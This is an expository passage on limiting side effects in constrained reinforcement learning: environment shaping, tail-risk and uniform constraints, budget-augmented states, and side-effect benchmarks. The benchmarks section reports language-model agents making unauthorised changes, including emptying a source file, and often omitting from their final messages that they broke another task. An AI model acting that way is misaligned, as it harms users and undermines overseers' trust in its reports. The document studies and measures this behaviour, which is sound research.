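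When a robot cannot avoid damage, a person can often remove the cause. Companies already adapt buildings to robots for other reasons. Amazon, for example, covered skylights in its warehouses to reduce glare. Saisubramanian and colleagues apply the same idea to side effects and call it environment shaping. The robot optimises its task without needing to know about side effects, while the designer of the environment, a person, chooses from a list of permitted changes, such as covering the rug, moving a vase or lowering a speed limit.

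Let $E$ be the current environment, $E_\omega$ the environment after change $\omega$, and $R_N(\pi,E)$ the penalty for following policy $\pi$ in $E$. The utility of a change is the damage it prevents minus its cost:

$$U_\pi(\omega) = R_N(\pi,E) - R_N(\pi,E_\omega) - \text{cost}(\omega).$$

Suppose a rug covers 20 cells and the robot dirties three of them per run, with a penalty of 5 each. Covering the rug takes 0.2 units of effort per cell and removing it takes 0.4, as in the experiments. Covering it has a utility of $15 - 4 = 11$ and removing it $15 - 8 = 7$, so the person should cover it. The formula requires an exchange rate between effort and damage, which the slack formulation does not need. The utility also depends on how many runs share the effort. A one-time change that takes 300 units adds only about 0.04 per run over a year of 20 runs a day.

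The search for a good change proceeds as follows:

1. The robot computes its best policy for the original environment and shows the person a number of sample runs.
2. The person infers the policy from these runs and estimates its penalty. If this is the lowest estimate so far, the person records the current environment as the best.
3. If the penalty is within the person's tolerance, the search ends.
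4. Otherwise, the person selects the untested change with the highest utility. If making no change is best, the search ends.
5. The person tentatively applies the selected change to the original environment, and the robot plans again. If it can still complete the task within its slack, it provides new sample runs. If it can't, the person discards the change.
6. The search returns to step 2. When it ends, the person keeps the best environment recorded.

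Testing every change may take too long, so the person can limit how many the algorithm considers. The algorithm then looks for a varied selection. If two changes lead to similar environments, it drops the more expensive one.

Saisubramanian and colleagues prove that this search never increases side effects and never stops the robot from completing its task within the slack. This is because the search records the original environment first, and replaces the recorded environment only with one where the robot can still do the task and the estimated penalty is lower. The search doesn't guarantee that the damage will be within the person's tolerance, because the permitted changes may be too weak or too expensive.

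The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the estimates. If the robot slips onto the rug in one run out of ten, two sample runs will include no slips 81 per cent of the time, while 50 runs will almost certainly include at least one. The guarantee also covers only the side effects that the person measures. A table that one robot moves out of its way may block another robot, or obstruct a task that the first robot has to do next week.

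Some changes don't affect the robot's policy. If the robot's model ignores the rug, covering it leaves the best route the same, so the robot needs no slack. Blocking access to the rug does alter the route. The person calculates the utility of a change as if the policy stayed fixed, so this estimate is more reliable for a cover than for a barrier. Removing or covering the rug is also robust, because the rug then stays clean whichever route the robot takes.

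### How well shaping worked

The box-pushing experiments had 24 possible changes and allowed the robot no slack. After at most five sample runs, the simulated person found a change that prevented the damage without affecting the robot's policy. Shaping worked whether or not the robot could have avoided the side effects. A budget of three changes did about as well as considering all 24. With 100 sample runs, the budget reduced the number of changes tested from six to three.

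In the driving experiments with potholes, the car had a slack of 25 per cent. A search through all the changes eliminated the side effects after ten sample runs. With a budget of four, the search only reduced them, so it had left out a change needed to eliminate them.

Learning from feedback failed in both domains, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage. The robot's state didn't include the rug, the vase or the potholes, and in box-pushing the robot also had no slack to avoid them. The result does show that shaping is most useful when the robot can't represent the harm or when nobody can modify its software. Shaping can also deal with harm that depends on a whole run, because the person evaluates complete runs and doesn't have to assign a penalty to each action.

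The simulated person always knew which changes were possible and could carry them out. A real owner may not have the skills to fill a pothole, or may misjudge what the robot will do after the furniture moves. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge both problems and assume that the list contains only changes the person can make. If nothing on the list reduces the damage enough, the owner has to accept the remaining damage or, if it is severe, stop the robot.

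## Checking what an average constraint can hide

A slack limits the expected task loss, and a side-effect budget limits the expected penalty, so both apply to an average over many runs. With a budget of 1, a robot may incur a penalty of 1 on every run, or no penalty on 99 runs out of 100 and a penalty of 100 on the other. Similarly, with a slack of two steps, a robot may lose two steps on every job, or get stuck for 200 steps on one job in a hundred and lose none on the others.

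Learning doesn't correct for what an average constraint hides. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, point out that a Lagrange multiplier responds only to the average cost. Two policies with the same average therefore produce the same update, however differently they spread the damage over runs.

The spread doesn't matter if the penalty scale is accurate, because a penalty of 100 is then exactly as bad as a hundred penalties of 1. But few penalty scales are that accurate, especially those learned from people who only approved or rejected the robot's actions. The damage may also fall on one household out of a hundred, which gains nothing from the clean floors of the other 99.

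### Limits on the worst runs

One remedy is to limit the average over the worst runs. Let $X$ be the total penalty in a single run, so that $C_1^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}[X]$. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ is the average penalty in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(X) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_X^{-1}(u)\, du ,$$

where $F_X^{-1}(u)$ is the smallest penalty that at least a fraction $u$ of runs stay within. To estimate $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$ from 100 test runs, a designer averages the ten highest penalties. The table compares three policies that all meet a budget of 1.

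| Policy | Average | Worst 10% | Worst 1% | Runs above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 every time | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Penalty of 10 in one run out of 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10% |
| Penalty of 100 in one run out of 100 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1% |

The worst tenth doesn't distinguish the last two policies, so the designer has to choose $\alpha$ to match the rarest accident that matters.

An average budget does imply a weak limit on the tail. Penalties are never negative, so the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs can't contribute more than the whole average:

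$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(X) \le \frac{C_1^{\pi}}{\alpha}.$$

A designer who wants the worst tenth of runs to average at most 1 can therefore set an ordinary budget of 0.1. This works with any method for average constraints, but it is stricter than necessary when the damage is evenly spread. For example, the robot that incurs a penalty of 1 on every run would exceed this budget, even though its worst tenth of runs averages only 1.

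Tetteh and Fleming measured the tail of the cost distribution for five standard algorithms that try to limit average cost. They used three tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated environments for constrained reinforcement learning, in which a robot moves among hazards for up to 1,000 steps with a cost budget of 25. Over 100 test runs per policy, the worst tenth of runs averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies also exceeded the budget on average, so reporting average cost would have revealed the problem. It would have hidden the failure of an algorithm called CPO, which averaged 19 on one task while its worst tenth of runs averaged 139.

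Tetteh and Fleming also tested OQ-SAC, a method that penalises actions according to their predicted tail cost. On an object-pushing task, its average cost was about 20, and the worst tenth of its runs averaged 204. The second figure is about ten times the first, which is the most the inequality above allows, so nearly all of the cost came from that tenth of the runs.

Stricter limits didn't help in the cluttered environments. As each of the four kinds of constraint tightened, the robot's return fell towards zero while the worst tenth stayed above about 130. Results were much better for simulated running robots with a speed limit. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, OQ-SAC earned a return of 2,868 with no violations in its worst tenth. A standard Lagrangian method earned 3,255, but its worst tenth averaged 597 violations.

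Something other than the tail penalty may have kept the tail within budget, because a version of OQ-SAC that penalised average cost also did so on both tasks where the researchers tried it. They suggest that the tail can be controlled on tasks where runs with low cost and high return are common. Every test run on HalfCheetah had low cost and high return, compared with 7 per cent on a navigation task with buttons. All the successes came from running tasks, so other differences between the tasks could also explain the pattern. Still, a designer can easily check how many test runs both finish the task and stay within the budget. If hardly any do, a tighter limit may only teach the robot to stop attempting the task.

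### Limits in every reachable state

A limit on the average also lets safe situations pay for dangerous ones, just as the kitchen jobs used up the slack that the hall jobs left over. Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications*, rule this out with the uniformly constrained MDP. Let $Q_1^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the expected penalty from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. The constraint is

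$$Q_1^{\pi}(s,a) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } (s,a) \text{ that } \pi \text{ reaches with positive probability.}$$

Suppose that in one run out of 100, the box starts to slide towards a vase and the robot can no longer stop it. The expected penalty is 1 at the start but 100 once the box is sliding, so the policy violates a uniform limit of 1. But the policy passes if the designer models the slide and the breakage as one possible result of a push and records only the push's average penalty of 1, because then no state has an expected penalty of 100.

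The constraint also does not count damage already done. Suppose each push across a strip of carpet has a penalty of 0.5, and half the time the box slips back and the robot must push again. Before every push, the expected penalty still to come is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1$, so the policy always meets a limit of 1. Yet one run in eight needs at least four pushes and has a total penalty of 2 or more.

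Zhou, Booher and colleagues solve this problem only approximately. Their algorithm gives the task less weight in a state as the predicted violations from that state increase. To derive it, they weight each state by how often the policy visits it, which brings back some of the averaging that the uniform constraint was meant to remove. They tested it in Safe Bench, a driving simulation, against a tuned weighted sum and Recovery RL, which switches to a separate recovery policy when the risk is too high. The table gives averages over three training runs.

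| Method | Task reward | Collisions | Lane violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 159.4 | 0.55 | 63.0 |
| Recovery RL | 124.8 | 0.24 | 33.4 |
| Zhou, Booher and colleagues | 83.2 | 0.078 | 13.0 |

Collisions fell by two thirds compared with Recovery RL. Reward also fell by a third, though Zhou, Booher and colleagues describe this loss as small. The trade-off was better for a simulated walking robot, which had 33 per cent fewer collisions and 5 per cent less reward. All these figures are averages, so they don't show whether the limit held in rarely visited states.

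### Carrying the damage so far in the state

An agent can limit the total damage in every run if its state records the damage so far, just as it can meet a deadline if its state includes the steps left. Without that record, it has to guess when to switch to harmless actions. *SCPO* (2023) illustrates this with a ten-step task and a cost limit of 5.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget $z$ to the state. Without discounting,

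$$z_0 = b, \qquad z_{t+1} = z_t - R_N(s_t,a_t).$$

Whenever $z$ is below zero, the agent incurs a large cost at every step instead of its ordinary task cost. In the carpet example, a budget of 1 allows two pushes, after which the robot must stop or find another way round. An infinite cost would enforce the budget with probability one if any policy can do so, but a learning algorithm needs a finite cost. In the reported tests, raising the cost from 0 to 100 reduced violations, but some returned at values of 10,000 and more, probably for numerical reasons.

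The extra variable also lets a designer limit the probability that a run's total penalty exceeds $b$. Without it, the expected counts in the linear program determine the average penalty but not how it varies between runs. Once the state records the damage so far, each run's final state includes its total, so the limit can be added as one more linear constraint. The variable makes the model larger, as the counter for splashes does.

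A method can record the damage on each run and still limit only the average. *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, by Jiang, Mai and colleagues, penalises only the runs that exceed the limit. In its example, two paths have a reward of 8 and a cost of 5, a third has a reward of 3 and a cost of 3, and the limit is 4. The agent must choose each path at least 10 per cent of the time. The policy the paper calls safe takes the third path on 80 per cent of runs. Its average cost is 3.4 (the paper gives 3.8), but one run in five exceeds the limit. The method needs a penalty weight of 1.1 to reach this policy, compared with 2.6 for a Lagrangian that penalises cost on every run.

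Sootla and colleagues tested their stricter version on a simulated pendulum with a budget of 30. They trained each algorithm five times and ran each resulting policy 100 times. None of the three algorithms exceeded the budget on any run when the state included the remaining budget, while the Lagrangian versions sometimes did. This is strong evidence but not proof of safety with probability one, since a policy that fails on average once in 200 runs would still have about an 8 per cent chance of passing all 500. In a more cluttered environment, a few runs did exceed the budget. Tetteh and Fleming had worse results with the same idea, as none of their four settings brought the worst tenth below 25. Including the remaining budget in the state helps only if the robot can still finish the job within that budget.

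Recent work builds on the same variable. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) computes in advance whether each remaining budget is enough to finish safely, and removes actions that would leave too little. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) lists several other variants, including one in which the limit must hold at every step.

### "Soft" and "hard" violation in online learning

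Averages can also hide damage during learning. Researchers in online learning measure this damage in two ways, called soft and hard violation. Both measure how far an agent has exceeded the same fixed budget, and the terms are unrelated to the distinction between soft and hard constraints.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, define both for an agent that uses policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$ in $K$ successive episodes. In terms of penalties, with $[x]_+ = \max(x,0)$,

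$$V_{\text{soft}} = \left[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(C_1^{\pi_k} - b\right)\right]_+, \qquad V_{\text{hard}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[C_1^{\pi_k} - b\right]_+ .$$

In the soft count, episodes under the budget cancel episodes over it, while the hard count adds up only the overruns. For example, the box-pushing robot alternated between routes B and D while learning to meet a budget of 2.5. Route B exceeds the budget by 2.5, and route D stays under it by the same amount. After 1,000 episodes, the soft violation is zero and the hard violation is 1,250.

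The hard count is stricter but still uses each policy's expected penalty. A robot that incurs a penalty of 100 in one run out of 100 has an expected penalty of 1, so under a budget of 1 it has no hard violation, even in the episode when it does the damage. Designers should also check whether a guarantee covers exploration. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues prove that hard violation grows roughly as $\sqrt{K}$ for the policies that their algorithm returns, but as $K^{7/8}$ for policies that include its exploratory actions. For $K = 10{,}000$ episodes, these rates give 100 and about 3,200, ignoring constants.

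### Tests made for side effects

A low measured penalty is reassuring only if the measurement covers the damage that matters. In 2017, Leike and co-authors introduced AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small environments that score the agent on a performance measure it can't see. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports scores for the side-effects test, in which a box blocks the way to the goal. Pushing the box straight down into a corner earns a visible reward of 45 but a hidden score of 35. Pushing it sideways takes longer and earns 43 on both. The sideways push loses 2 points of visible reward but avoids a hidden penalty of 10, so an agent that knows the penalty can avoid it with a slack of 2.

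SafeLife, which Wainwright and Eckersley released in 2019, uses larger and more varied environments. These environments follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow, move and die without any action by the agent. The side-effect score compares the final board with the inaction baseline.

Researchers still use the Gridworlds as small test cases. The 2026 paper used five of them, and *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) used three, including the box and the vase on a conveyor belt. But several benchmarks from 2026 test language-model agents that work with real or simulated software. They keep the Gridworlds' central idea of grading the task and the damage separately.

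*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task lists the changes that the user has authorised, and a program counts any other change as a side effect. For example, an agent that should only answer a customer's email may also comment on a linked ticket. In *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026), an existing task occupies a resource that the agent needs, such as a meeting room or memory on a graphics processor. Separate programs check whether the agent's task succeeded and whether the existing one still works. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents harmless requests and runs a hidden test for a particular kind of damage. In one case, an agent had to append one file to another without duplicating text if the script ran again, and it prevented the duplication by emptying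 the source file.

| Benchmark | Cases | Runs that completed the task with a side effect | Why this isn't a typical rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABench | 201 | 11.4% | Every task contains a trap, and minor changes count as much as serious ones |
| ClashBench | 268 | 44.5% | Every case contains a conflict over a resource |
| VeriHarm-Bench | 150 | 58.2% | The researchers kept only cases in which a weaker agent had done the damage |

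The SABench figure also includes ambiguous requests, where any change made before asking the user counts as a violation. Without them, 4.1 per cent of successful runs had a side effect. Despite these limitations, the benchmarks show that task success is a poor measure of damage. Two models in *Task Success Is Not Enough* each completed about 88 per cent of tasks, but one made unauthorised changes in 7.5 per cent of runs and the other in 23.9 per cent. Agents may also fail to report what they did. In 31.9 per cent of the ClashBench runs in which an agent finished its task by breaking another, its final message mentioned neither the conflict nor its action, so Xie and colleagues were right to inspect the environment directly.

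### A checklist for a finished policy

A designer can combine these methods in five checks, using the box-pushing robot's actual surroundings or the most realistic simulation available.

1. Record the distribution of penalties by severity. Count the runs with no damage, mild damage and severe damage, and report the average, the worst tenth and the single worst run. An accident that happens once in 100 runs has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in 100 tests, but only a 5 per cent chance of not appearing in 300.
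2. Compare the task loss with the slack. Measure the loss from the best known task policy on the same jobs, with the same discounting as the planner. Then look at individual runs, since a robot that randomises between routes can meet the slack on average and still exceed it on half of its jobs.
3. Test each starting point separately, because pooled results can hide one that bears all the delay or all the damage. Include a few positions that the plan never visits.
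4. Look for features missing from the state. Compare predicted and observed penalties, and group the differences by things that the model leaves out, such as the floor surface, the time of day or the presence of another robot. A correct average prediction isn't enough, because it can hide the difference between rug and floor.
5. Look for effects outside the penalty. List the changes that the task permits, and have someone who didn't design the penalty compare the surroundings before and after a run. Where other people or machines are active, compare the result with the inaction baseline instead. Keep some of these checks out of training so that they remain an independent test.
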